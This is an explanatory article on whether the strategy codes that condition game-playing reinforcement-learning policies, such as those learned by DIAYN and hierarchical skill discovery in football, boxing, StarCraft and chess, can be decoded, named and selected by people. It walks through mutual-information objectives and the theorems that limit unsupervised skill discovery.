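# Can people name and choose the strategies encoded in game-playing policies?

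## What is a strategy code, and when can a person be said to understand one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a number called the reward after each action. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that tend to lead to more reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each state of the game. A policy is usually written π(a|s), where s is the state and a is the action. In a football game, s might hold the positions and speeds of the players and the ball, and a might be "pass to teammate 2" or "move left".

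Training of this kind normally produces one way of playing. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the resulting agents do their tasks well but give users little control over how they do them. One remedy is a conditioned policy, written π(a|s,z), which takes a second input, z, called the strategy code. Changing z changes the probabilities of the actions, even though the network and the state stay the same. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) calls the policy's behaviour while z is fixed a skill.

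Formally this changes little. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, let the reward depend on the code z as well, and train the policy to maximise the expected reward over codes drawn from some distribution. But a network can learn to play well without using z, so the training has to make the policy depend on it. In some systems people write a reward for each style of play, and in others the codes come from recorded human games. In a third kind, the training objective only favours behaviour that differs from one code to the next, and the meaning of each code emerges without human supervision. It is far from obvious that these emergent codes match strategies a person could name, foresee and pick.

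### The forms a code takes

The simplest code is a number from a short list. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, train simulated robots to wrestle, fence, box and play air hockey with five or six codes each. Their network receives the number as a one-hot vector, which has a one in the position of the chosen code and zeros elsewhere. For example, code 3 out of five is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). This format implies no order among the codes, and a person can't choose a fraction of one.

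A continuous vector can specify how strongly a policy follows each style. The football agents of Sun and colleagues take a list of parameters for ten behaviours, some ranging from 0 to 1 and others either on or off. Capobianco and colleagues use a vector made up mostly of weights, each multiplying the reward for one style. These weights can be negative. In the racing game Gran Turismo, a negative weight on the reward for sparing the tyres produced a car that drifts through corners.

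Codes can also be richer than a row of numbers. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), takes a table of statistics about what a human player built in a recorded game. In chess, *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) uses a sentence, which can specify an opening or a strength of play.

A code's form does little to determine its meaning. A one-hot code may stand for "attack" because somebody wrote a reward for attacking, or for whatever training happened to attach to it. A code is grounded when human data, human labels or language fix its meaning during training. A post-hoc label is a name somebody gives a code after training, based on watching or measuring what it does.

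### Who sets the code during play

In the Sony games the user sets the code and can choose a style at run time, but other agents choose their own codes. *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery* (Yang, Borovikov and Zha, 2020) gives each player in a simulated sports team two policies. The higher-level policy picks one of four or eight codes based on what is happening in the game, and the lower-level policy carries out that code for ten time steps before the higher-level one picks again. The robots of Rho and colleagues work the same way during training.

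In other systems, a network computes the code from what the agent observes, so there is no menu to choose from. In *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a network takes each unit's observation and produces the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution. The system draws a vector from that distribution to serve as the unit's role embedding, and another network turns the vector into the parameters of that unit's policy. Some recent agents for mixed human-machine teams also find their own codes. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) infers its teammate's type and adapts to it, and the policy in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) takes a learned latent pattern as its extra input.

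A person controls the strategy only when they set the code. In the other arrangements, the strategy changes when the game changes, and people can observe the change but not control it. They could try to override whatever changes the strategy, and how hard that is depends on what they have to replace.

A higher-level policy is easy to remove because the lower-level policy takes one of a few codes as input and works the same way whoever chose it. Rho and colleagues replace the higher-level policy after training with a person at a keyboard, who has one key for each code. Yang and colleagues also note that fixing the code gives outside control over a player. However, the lower-level policy was trained on each code mainly in the situations where the higher-level policy chose it. If the higher-level policy always picked the defensive code when the other side had the ball, a coach who picks that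 code while his own side has the ball is asking the players for something they have hardly ever done.

Overriding a computed code takes more work. A person would have to find usable vectors, perhaps by recording them from past games, and then feed one in at every step in place of the network's output. In training, the policy only received vectors that matched the unit's observations at the time, so a frozen vector would soon create combinations that never occurred in training. One alternative is activation steering, which alters a trained network's internal values while it runs. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that it has been used to make an agent favour different goals, but they only propose it for teams of agents.

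The commands in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) are a halfway case. People playing the team game Honor of Kings can send their computer teammates commands made up of a place on the map, an event and a time limit, such as "come to the dragon and attack it until it is dead". A selector network then chooses which of the current commands each agent follows. Even when it chooses the person's command, the system keeps the place but replaces the event with whichever one the agent's training rates best there. A person who orders an attack on the dragon therefore controls, at most, where an agent goes.

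### Decodable, nameable, selectable

A code is decodable if a trained network can recover it from the behaviour it produces. This network is called the discriminator, or the decoder in some papers. Several systems include its success in the reward, which is the idea behind the method of Eysenbach and colleagues. Yang and colleagues define interpretability itself as "the decodability of a latent skill from an agent's observed behavior". This definition is clear and measurable, but a skill can meet it even if no person understands the skill.

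The quantity behind it is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a team has four codes and uses each a quarter of the time. Somebody who has seen none of the play needs two yes-or-no questions to find out which code is on, so the uncertainty is two bits. If the play always gives the code away, watching removes all of that uncertainty and the mutual information is two bits. If the play only reveals whether the code is one of the first two or one of the last two, a single question remains, and the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If the team plays the same way under every code, it is zero. In symbols,

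I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the code before watching and H(Z|S) is what remains after seeing the states of the game. Eysenbach and colleagues use natural logarithms, so that two bits become about 1.39, but only the unit differs.

With four codes, the mutual information between code and behaviour can be at most two bits. A team can reach that maximum with four recognisable tactics, or just by drifting a metre left, right, forwards or backwards depending on the code. Eysenbach and colleagues noted that a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully different, so they also encourage randomness to drive the skills further apart. Rho and colleagues go further, concluding that maximising mutual information mostly assigns behaviours to codes, and that something else has to supply worthwhile behaviours.

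A code is nameable if people can describe it in words that let others recognise or predict what it does. It is selectable if a person can set it during play and get the behaviour they wanted. A code can be decodable without being nameable or selectable. Suppose a three-against-three football team has four codes, all of which a discriminator identifies almost without error.

- **Code 1.** Whenever the opponents have the ball, all three players run at the one who has it. Spectators call this pressing, other people pick it out of a set of clips from that word alone, and a coach who switches it on gets it.
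- **Code 2.** The team plays an ordinary game, except that its runs bend slightly to the left and it passes a little more often than usual. The discriminator adds up hundreds of such deviations. Spectators see nothing, and whatever they write down is of no help to the next person.
- **Code 3.** The players wait near their own goal and break forward when they win the ball. "Counter-attack" is a good name for the clips. But the clips come from games in which a higher-level policy used the code only against opponents who had pushed far upfield. When a coach selects it against a cautious side, the players stand in front of their goal and stay there.
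- **Code 4.** The team keeps the ball with short, safe passes, and people readily recognise "possession play". Under pressure near its own goal, however, it shoots at once from any distance.

People cannot name what code 2 does, while code 3 fails when somebody tries to use it. *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (Schmid and Frosio, 2026) gives a real, milder example of the second failure. It describes an agent for the racing game Trackmania with a setting for how much to keep to the middle of the road. The setting is easy to understand, but it had little effect overall. The car was in the middle 37% of the time at the lowest setting and 43% at the highest, compared with 45% for an agent trained without the setting. The setting clearly affected the driving in the first curve, but its effect faded later. The researchers attribute this to small errors that carried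 the car away from situations in its training data.

Code 4 passes the recognition test, but its name gives the coach the wrong expectation just when it matters. A separate test should therefore check whether a person who knows the name can predict what the agent will do next. Similar experiments exist for other kinds of explanation. In *ReShap* (2026), participants saw selected moments from Atari games, together with a readable version of the agent's policy, and had to predict the agent's action. A test for strategy codes would give participants the name instead of the readable policy and compare their predictions with those of people who got no name. The comparison is needed because anybody can guess that a footballer will often move towards the ball.

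Asking people whether they feel they understand is not a sufficient test of understanding. In a study with 20 participants, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that a new kind of summary helped people answer questions about how a team coordinates, though their ratings showed only a limited preference for it. Poupart and colleagues also warn that methods for explaining a network after training often produce measures with little predictive power.

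To predict what a code will do, a player also has to consider the situation. One of Rho and colleagues' boxing robots leans backwards when the player switches from code 5 to code 2, and throws a strong forward punch when the player switches back. The same key also has different effects in different postures. Players can learn these dependencies, and the researchers regard a few of them as useful, but the name of a single code will not convey them.

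### Why not simply write a reward?

A coach who wants a team to press high could in principle write a reward for pressing and train a new policy, but such a reward is hard to write well. If players are rewarded for being close to the opponent with the ball, they may learn to shadow that opponent indefinitely, since a successful tackle ends the reward. If they are rewarded for tackles in the opponents' half, they may learn to give the ball away there in order to win it back. "Protect the healer", in a battle game, is also hard to turn into a reward, because rewarding the healer's survival may teach the team to keep it in a far corner where it heals nobody.

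People who build these systems also find it hard to specify behaviour with rewards or rules. Yang and colleagues warn that hand-written rewards for skills are easy to misspecify and can lead to unintended behaviour. Gao and colleagues think it may be impossible to write a separate reward for every event in Honor of Kings. Sun and colleagues note that no clear rule determines whether a team has carried out an abstract tactical instruction. Schmid and Frosio observe that experts may easily describe in words what they find hard to quantify.

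Ready-made codes avoid the problem because the coach can watch what each one does and choose the one that looks like pressing. This works only if one of the codes does encode pressing and still looks like pressing in later matches against different opponents.

Writing rewards can still work. Capobianco and colleagues wrote 18 style components for the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West. Sun and colleagues reward ten separate behaviours and use a language model to translate a tactical sentence into settings for them, so nobody has to write a reward for the sentence itself. However, users can only ask for combinations of behaviours that a designer thought of beforehand. Codes that emerge in training might include a strategy that nobody thought of, which is the best reason to want them despite the doubts about their names.

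### The games

In the strategy game StarCraft II, each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources and raises an army. A player loses when all their buildings are gone. Players cannot see much of what their opponents do. A full game lasts around ten minutes, and Vinyals and colleagues count about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) notes that the publisher has released millions of games between human players, so researchers have many examples of human strategy to use.

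The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) uses only the combat from StarCraft. A few units fight a few enemies. Each friendly unit is a separate agent with its own limited view, and all of them share one reward.

Yang and colleagues use the Simple Team Sports Simulator, a stripped-down ball game for two teams of three. A player can shoot, pass, move in one of four directions or do nothing, and play stops when a team scores or after 500 time steps.

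In Honor of Kings, two teams of five fight over a map. Each player controls one of more than a hundred heroes, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's crystal. Players coordinate by placing signals on a small map.

Chess is useful here because players named its openings and rated one another's strength long before anyone trained a network to play it. Researchers can therefore compare a code with a vocabulary they did not invent for the purpose.

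## Does training for distinct behaviour produce strategies people recognise?

DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", is Eysenbach and colleagues' method for learning skills without a task reward. It rewards the policy only for behaviour that reveals the policy's code. Rho and colleagues add nearly the same reward to a game's own reward. Because DIAYN uses no other reward, it shows clearly what rewarding distinct behaviour can and can't do by itself.

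### How DIAYN works

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, but the steps would be the same for a football team.

1. At the start of an episode, such as a match, the program draws a code z at random. All codes are equally likely, and the code stays the same until the episode ends.
2. The policy π(a|s,z) chooses actions.
3. At each step the discriminator receives the state, but not the code, and gives a probability for every code. The probability it gives to the code really in use is q(z|s).
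4. The policy receives the reward log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the chance of drawing that code in step 1.
5. The training algorithm makes rewarding actions more likely, and it trains the discriminator on the same states with the true code as the right answer.

Suppose there are four codes, each with p(z) = 0.25, and the discriminator gives the right one a probability of 0.9. The reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.25 = ln(0.9/0.25) ≈ 1.28. If the discriminator gives every code a probability of 0.25, the reward is zero. If it gives the right code only 0.05, the reward is ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61. The maximum reward per step is ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

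At first the policy plays much the same way under every code, with small accidental differences. For example, the players might stand slightly further left under code 3. The discriminator learns to associate the left with code 3, so the policy gets more reward by moving further left under that code, and the accidental difference becomes a convention. The policy and the discriminator both do better when the code is easy to guess.

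The term log p(z) is a constant, but it affects whether the policy benefits from longer episodes. Because log q(z|s) is never above zero, a policy that received only this term would lose a little reward at every step and would do best to end the episode quickly. In a game that stops when somebody scores, it could do this by scoring an own goal. Subtracting log p(z) makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so the policy gains by continuing to play.

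The reward is one part of a larger objective:

F = I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S).

A high value of I(S;Z) means the code controls which states the agent reaches. H(A|S) is the randomness of the actions in a given state, across all the skills. I(A;Z|S) is how much information the actions provide about the code once the state is known. Eysenbach and colleagues subtract it because they want the skills to differ in ways an observer could notice, and an observer can't tell if a robot arm grips a cup harder without moving it.

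The same objective can be rearranged into the form that the training uses:

F = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z).

H(Z) is highest when all codes are equally likely, and DIAYN fixes them that way. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned how often to draw each code. It soon drew only a handful, because codes that were already distinct came up more often and got most of the training. The term −H(Z|S) is high when the state reveals the code. Nobody can compute it exactly in a large game, so DIAYN uses the discriminator's estimate in place of the true probability. A poor discriminator can only make the skills look less distinct than they are. H(A|S,Z) is high when each skill acts as randomly as possible. A skill that acts randomly near the states another skill visits will end up in them and become hard to identify, so this term drives skills apart.

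On simple robots, the method produced behaviour that people could easily describe. A two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, to do flips and to fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but it did not learn to walk in a straight line, which is probably the first thing a person would have asked for.

Eysenbach and colleagues also tried a way to select a skill without naming it. A person supplies a recording of the wanted behaviour, and the discriminator picks the code most likely to have produced its states. The cheetah imitated standing upright, flipping and falling on its face this way, but failed at a handstand. A coach could similarly show a clip of a press instead of asking for "pressing", but the method would return the closest code even if none was a good match.

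### The same reward for a code that nobody would name

The objective does not refer to attack, defence or any other human category. If codes 1 and 2 swap all their behaviour, the score stays the same. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), which studies a family of methods that includes DIAYN, describes the codes as having "no intrinsic meaning prior to training". Arbitrary numbering is harmless because people can learn that code 3 means "press", but it is a problem that the objective also does not specify which behaviours should share a code.

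Suppose a team either attacks or defends, on either the left or the right, with all four combinations equally likely. The code is a single bit, which could stand for "attack" or for "attack XOR left", meaning that exactly one of "attack" and "left" is true.

| Behaviour | Code "attack" | Code "attack XOR left" |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the left | 1 | 0 |
| Attack on the right | 1 | 1 |
| Defend on the left | 0 | 1 |
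| Defend on the right | 0 | 0 |

Each code takes both values equally often, so H(Z) is one bit. The table shows that the full behaviour determines the code, so the remaining uncertainty is zero. Each code therefore carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit about behaviour, and a discriminator that receives both features can decode either code equally well.

The difference appears when an observer looks at one feature at a time. Under the code "attack", an observer who knows that the team is attacking knows the code. Under the XOR code, an attacking team has code 0 half the time and code 1 half the time, so the observer's uncertainty is still one bit and the information gained is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Knowing only that the play is on the left also gives no information. Spectators who watched clips of the two XOR codes would see as many attacks, and as much play on the left, in one set as in the other. The code can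 be described as "attacks on the right or defends on the left", but few people would think of that description, and it would be of little use to a coach.

As the number of features grows, codes that match no single feature soon outnumber those that do. Suppose all behaviours are equally likely and a code splits them into two equal groups. Two yes-or-no features give four behaviours, which can be split in three ways, two of which match a single feature. Three features give eight behaviours and 35 splits, of which three match a feature. Four features give 6,435 splits, of which four match. Training doesn't choose a split at random, but every one of these splits carries one bit, so maximising mutual information doesn't favour those that match a feature.

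Eysenbach and colleagues prove a simple case of this indifference. In a square grid where an agent can move up, down, left and right, two skills can divide the squares into top and bottom or into left and right, and the two divisions are equally good. Without the term for random actions, the skills needn't cover the grid, and two skills that each stand still in a different corner get the maximum score.

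Mutual information doesn't depend on the size of movements either. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, point out that I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z) for any invertible transformation f of the states. Shrinking all of a team's movements to a tenth of their size is such a transformation, so the score stays the same as long as the discriminator can still detect the differences, though spectators may no longer notice them. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) likewise gives this kind of objective as the reason some methods learn only simple, static skills.

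### What moves codes towards human categories

Mutual information leaves so much open that a good deal of what the codes mean depends on other design choices, such as what the discriminator receives. Eysenbach and colleagues show that it can receive a function f(s) of the state, which changes the reward to log q(z|f(s)) − log p(z). When they gave it only the position of the ant's centre of mass, the skills differed in where the ant went, and a higher-level policy that used them did better at a navigation task. In the football example, a discriminator that received only whether the team was attacking could not predict the XOR code better than chance, so that code would earn no reward, while the code "attack" would earn the full amount.

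Limiting the discriminator to chosen features is a form of supervision, because somebody has to know which features matter. Park and colleagues object that it takes manual work and narrows the range of skills. It can also leave other behaviour uncontrolled. A discriminator limited to the ball's position will encourage codes that move the ball to different places, but the players may do anything else at the same time. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, a method from 2024, tries to prevent this by rewarding information about one chosen variable and penalising information about the others. According to *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), the penalty doesn't always work, because it doesn't directly reduce side effects. If a skill disturbs a second variable in the same way whatever the code, that variable carries no information about the code, so there is nothing to penalise.

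The number of codes matters as well. With four codes instead of two, each combination in the table can have its own code, and all four have obvious names. But if a game offers three broad plans and the policy has 64 codes, most of the codes have to differ in details within a plan. Achiam and colleagues trained one agent with up to hundreds of codes by starting with a few and adding more whenever the decoder's probability for the correct code reached about 0.86. A decoder can distinguish hundreds of codes more easily than people can name them.

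Human names for strategies often describe an order of events, so it also matters how long a stretch of play the discriminator receives. A team that wins the ball near its own goal and breaks forward may pass through the same positions as a team that loses the ball upfield and falls back, but in the opposite order. DIAYN scores each state separately, so it can't tell these two apart if the states contain only positions. It can handle skills that share some states, such as a hallway leading to different parts of a room, as long as the skills separate at some point.

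Achiam and colleagues instead let the decoder read a whole episode, to find behaviour like "move in a circle" rather than "go to X". The decoder received only the changes between 11 evenly spaced observations, so that fast jitters didn't count as a difference. They also withheld the actions, because a policy could otherwise signal its code through them and ignore the environment. The method performed much like DIAYN on their measures, but found some qualitatively different behaviour. They cautioned that judging such behaviour is partly subjective.

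How long the policy keeps a code also limits what the code can represent. The higher-level policy of Rho and colleagues chooses a new code every ten steps, which at their control rates is a sixth of a second in most of the games and a third of a second in boxing. A code that brief can represent a punch or a turn, but hardly a plan for the match.

A task reward can also rule out useless behaviour. Without one, training can reward falling over in a distinctive way as much as running. In *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity*, Gangwani, Peng and Zhou (2020) rewarded a group of policies both for doing a task well and for differing from one another. A robot arm trained this way learned to put a peg into a hole from many different postures. People may not have names for these skills, though, because a task reward only requires that each one work.

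Without such guidance, bodies with many joints are particularly difficult. Achiam and colleagues got natural-looking finger movements from a simulated hand, but a simulated toddler never learned to crawl or walk naturally. They took this as evidence that purely information-based objectives can capture human expectations poorly. Two papers use outside information to give the codes meaning. For bodies with many joints, *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) arranges the codes around reference data before the agent starts to explore. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, add labels for relevant kinds of behaviour during training.

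### What the theorems guarantee

Several mathematical results are relevant to whether unsupervised training could find human categories reliably. The best-known negative result concerns disentangled representations, in which each number corresponds to one independent factor in the data, such as the colour or position of an object in a picture.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no unsupervised method can find a disentangled representation without assumptions about both the models and the data. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions leave the distribution of the factors unchanged but mix them, so that every output depends on every input almost everywhere. The pictures alone therefore don't determine whether the original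 factors or the mixed ones produced them.

A football version makes this easier to see. Let a be how aggressively a team plays and w how widely it spreads out, and suppose that the two are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Now define

u = (a + w)/√2 and v = (a − w)/√2.

Like a and w, u and v are independent and follow the standard bell curve. A policy with the code (u, v) can play in exactly the same range of ways as one with the code (a, w). But raising u makes the team both more aggressive and wider, so neither u nor v has a simple name.

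The theorem is about representations learned from existing data. A conditioned policy produces its own data and has no "true" code to recover, but the same argument applies. Replacing z with f(z) as the input to a trained policy changes neither the range of behaviour nor the mutual information, so the objective can't favour the version whose dimensions people can name. This matters most for vectors such as role embeddings. A one-hot code has no independently adjustable dimensions to mix, and the problem there takes the form of the XOR grouping.

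Locatello and colleagues rule out only success without assumptions. They note that real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. To test whether existing methods do this, they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. They found that the random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels. A longer account, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a model can count as disentangled by one measure and not by another. If the same holds for strategy codes, someone who trains 50 policies hoping that one has nameable codes will have to look at what the codes do.

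Skill learning may be less erratic than that. Eysenbach and colleagues found that changing the seed had no noticeable effect on the skills DIAYN learned. Rho and colleagues report that different seeds gave different sets of skills, but movement and striking kept appearing. Even if training produced the same code every time, though, that code could be the XOR code.

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) ask what skills a learner ends up with if it succeeds in maximising mutual information. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later times counting for less. The achievable combinations of shares form a solid with flat faces and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one best policy lies at a corner.

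They prove that the learned skills all lie at corners, so each skill is the best policy for some reward. They also prove that, barring certain coincidences of distance, there are at most as many distinct skills as states. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there are at most ten distinct skills but up to about a million corners. Any codes beyond the limit duplicate existing skills, and many policies that are best for some reward never get a code.

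They also report a more favourable result, a guarantee about how well an agent can learn something new later. If the agent must prepare for an unknown reward that an adversary will choose, the best starting point is the average of the states that the skills visit. This assumes an idealised way of adapting, in which the agent directly adjusts the share of time it spends in each state and is penalised for moving away from the starting point.

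None of this supplies names for the skills. The rewards in "best for some reward" include ones that no person would write, such as three points for one arrangement of the players and minus two for another. The bound on the number of skills has little practical effect in StarCraft, which has far more states than anybody could want codes. The missing policies are a more serious problem, because the strategy a coach wants may be among them however many codes there are. The same mathematics gives codes only to the policies furthest from the average, so extremes such as all-out defence should be more likely to appear than a balanced game. These results hold for a simplified model in which each skill can have its own network. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that practical systems are less flexible, which may change the result.

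A more recent theorem comes closer to a positive answer. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, study a method called Contrastive Successor Features. Its code z is a direction, drawn evenly from all directions in a space with several dimensions. A network φ turns each observation o into a list of features, and the reward for going from o to the next observation o′ is

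(φ(o′) − φ(o)) · z.

The agent therefore earns reward for changing the features in the direction the code specifies. Reizinger and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, φ(o) = As, where s is the true state and A is a fixed table of numbers. Each learned feature is then a weighted sum of the true state variables, which they describe as the state being identifiable up to a linear transformation.

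The proof depends on demanding conditions. There must be enough codes, pointing in enough directions. The changes of state under each code must cluster around it in a particular way, while the changes under all codes together must be spread evenly over all directions. Each change must belong to a single code, different states must give different observations, and training must reach the best possible solution. The proof covers only this method, and Reizinger and colleagues leave open whether similar results hold more widely.

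They tested the claim on simulated robots, where the true state is available, by fitting the table A and measuring how much of the state it recovered. The fit was good when the network received the robot's state directly. When the network worked from images, the fit was still good for the features themselves but only moderate for changes in them. A small fixed set of codes gave a worse fit and covered less of the state space. This makes it hard to offer people the short list of choices they need, because the guarantee depends on having many directions.

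The theorem shows that training for distinct skills can make a network learn the state of the world, but the features it learns may mix the state's variables. Suppose the state has two variables, b for how far upfield the ball is and d for how many players are behind it, and the network learns the features b + d and b − d. These features satisfy the theorem because they lose no information, but the code (1, 0) then rewards the team equally for moving the ball upfield and for getting players behind it. Undoing the mixing requires the true values of b and d in a sample of states, and unsupervised learning was supposed to work without such labels.

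Even if the mixing were undone, a person would have names only for the variables of the state, such as "ball position". No single variable or direction of change can describe a counter-attack, because it is a rule about what to do in different situations: players stay back while the opponents have the ball, and run when the opponents lose it.

### When the easiest distinctions are the human ones

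A strong objection is that the walls, goals, opponents and rules of a game favour some distinctions over others, while the theorems concern what could happen when nothing does. People's words for strategies developed around these same features, so a method that looks for the easiest distinctions may find the ones people use.

DIAYN gives some reason to expect recognisable strategies. At the border between two skills, random actions make an agent stray into the wrong territory, so the objective scores higher when borders are short. In an oblong grid, two skills should therefore divide the length rather than the width. If two rooms are joined by a door, the border should fall at the door, and the skills will correspond to "this room" and "that room". A football pitch is longer than it is wide, so two skills for a single roaming player should split it at the halfway line into "own half" and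 "opponents' half", names that any spectator would give.

Rho and colleagues take this further by using the game to supply behaviour worth assigning to codes. A boxer has to move, hit and avoid blows to win, so those are the behaviours available for the codes. To measure the effect, they recorded a five-second clip of each skill and had a vision-language model, which takes in video and produces text, describe it in one sentence. They then computed how much the descriptions differed in meaning, counting the difference as zero if the model described either clip as meaningless. Their skills scored about twice as high as the best rival method on the ant and on the humanoid, and 28% higher on the robot arm. None of the rival methods, which included DIAYN, learned from a game.

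The score is good evidence that the game made behaviour easier to describe, but weaker evidence that it produced names people could use. A model wrote the descriptions, and nobody checked whether they helped a person predict anything. For the robot arm, the prompt fixed the kind of name in advance by asking which region of the table the arm moved over. Each clip also started from a similar resting position and used one code throughout.

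In air hockey, each code, held alone, moves the arm to one part of the table and leaves it there. The fast strokes that hit the puck come from switching between codes. "Bottom right" is an accurate name for such a code, but a player couldn't learn how to score from it.

Training also included human guidance beyond the rules of the games. In boxing, Rho and colleagues rewarded the robot for damaging the opponent, facing it and moving closer to it, and penalised jerky movement. In sumo, they rewarded each step towards the opponent and each push towards the edge. These are ordinary training aids and don't specify which behaviour each code should produce, but some of the sensible behaviour appeared because people had rewarded it.

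Structure can also lead training away from the strategies people would name. Park and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with a pushable object in front of it. A person asked to list things to do there would surely mention moving the object. With DIAYN, the arm learned to move its gripper to different places but not to push the object, because moving the gripper was easier and already made the codes distinct. With their own method, which gave more weight to changes the agent still had difficulty making, the arm learned to push the object in different directions.

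Strategy games have many differences in behaviour that are easy to identify. For example, a StarCraft player can put the first building on the left or the right of the base, and a discriminator could detect the difference from a single state. The differences between an early attack and a slow build-up take minutes to unfold and depend on what the opponent does. The policy has to deal with both strategies to win, but it can do so without the codes recording them.

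## What have discovered codes turned out to mean in team sports and chess?

Yang and colleagues trained players in their three-against-three ball game with unnamed codes, then examined what behaviour each code produced. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) did much the same with a chess program that contains ten players. A person can set the code by hand in both systems, and both games have a rich vocabulary for describing play, so there should be a good chance of finding codes that people can name.

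### How the ball game shaped the codes

The method of Yang and colleagues is called HSD, for hierarchical learning with skill discovery. The team earns 1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one, 0.1 for winning the ball and −0.1 for losing it, plus a tiny amount for each step in possession. The higher-level policies, which pick the codes, learn from this reward alone. The lower-level policy, which carries the codes out, learns from a mixture:

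R = α · (team reward) + (1 − α) · p(z|τ).

Here τ is the ten-step stretch of play a player produced under code z, and p(z|τ) is the probability the decoder gives to the right code. Training starts with α = 1, so at first only the game matters. Whenever the team wins more than 70% of its evaluation games, α falls by 0.01, but never below 0.6.

Even with α at its minimum of 0.6, playing recognisably can earn a player more than anything in the game except a goal. With four codes, a player whose code is obvious earns 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 from the decoder for each stretch, compared with 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 if the decoder can only guess. The difference of 0.3 is five times what the player earns for winning the ball, which is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Late in training, then, there can be a strong incentive to play recognisably even where that does little for the team.

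When Yang and colleagues withheld the team reward from the lower-level policy, the team did worse than all the others they compared. The best team had the same two-level design, but instead of discovered skills it used two strategies that any spectator could name, scoring and taking the ball from an opponent, each with a hand-written reward. Part of its advantage was that each player was rewarded for its own actions, so training didn't have to determine which player had earned the team reward.

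### What the decoder could not detect

Yang and colleagues removed everything about the other players from the decoder's input but kept information about who had the ball. They also used only every second step and gave the decoder the changes between observations instead of the observations themselves.

Without data on the other players, the decoder can't distinguish a defender who is following an opponent from one who happens to be running the same way. Yang and colleagues argue that this loses little, because a defender's movement depends only weakly on players far away. They also deliberately left out skills that require two or more players to coordinate, but many names for tactics in team sports describe such skills. In a one-two, for example, one player passes and another returns the ball. Several players can still act together if each picks a suitable code, and Yang and colleagues did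 see players group together to steal the ball. "Pressing" would then name a combination of codes, and a coach would have to set the codes for all three players to get it.

Giving the decoder only changes has a different drawback. A player waiting beside his own goal and one waiting beside the opponents' goal both produce a row of zeros. Yang and colleagues wanted this because it discourages training from using several codes for standing still in different places. However, "stay back" and "stay forward" are among the first instructions a coach would give, and the decoder can distinguish them only by how the players move before they stop.

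The lower-level policy receives the positions and speeds of the other players, so it can react differently to different opponents under the same code, and the decoder may not detect this. Rho and colleagues, whose design closely resembles HSD, hide the opponent from the lower-level policy too, so that a skill keeps the same meaning whoever the opponent is. As a result, no single skill can be a response to an opponent. A code can mean "guard", for example, but whoever picks the codes has to choose it when the opponent punches.

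Settings that involve cooperation can be difficult to learn even when people have defined them in advance. In *UBCL*, Cilan and Özgövde (2025) trained agents for a two-against-two game in which players collect coins and diamonds and attack each other. Their code has six settings with fixed meanings, such as the share of a player's score that comes from killing opponents and the average distance to the teammate. An agent earns reward for moving its own statistics closer to the requested ones. The agents matched the settings for types of score accurately, but they made large errors on distance to the teammate, because the teammate was often pursuing a different target. Cilan and Özgövde call this distance the most challenging setting to learn.

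### Reading the skills from event counts

In their fuller definition, Yang and colleagues call a policy interpretable if it "produces events and actions in a consistent or distinguishable manner". Following this closely, they had one trained policy with four codes play 100 games and counted shots, goals, passes, steals and rebounds under each code. They also recorded how often each code led to each action and where on the field the players used it.

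| Code | What stood out | A name that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Moved mostly towards the opponents' goal | Go forward |
| 1 | Took the most shots, moved left more often, waited near the opponents' goal | Attack |
| 2 | Made the most steals, moved back more than the others, appeared mainly when the opponents had the ball | Defend |
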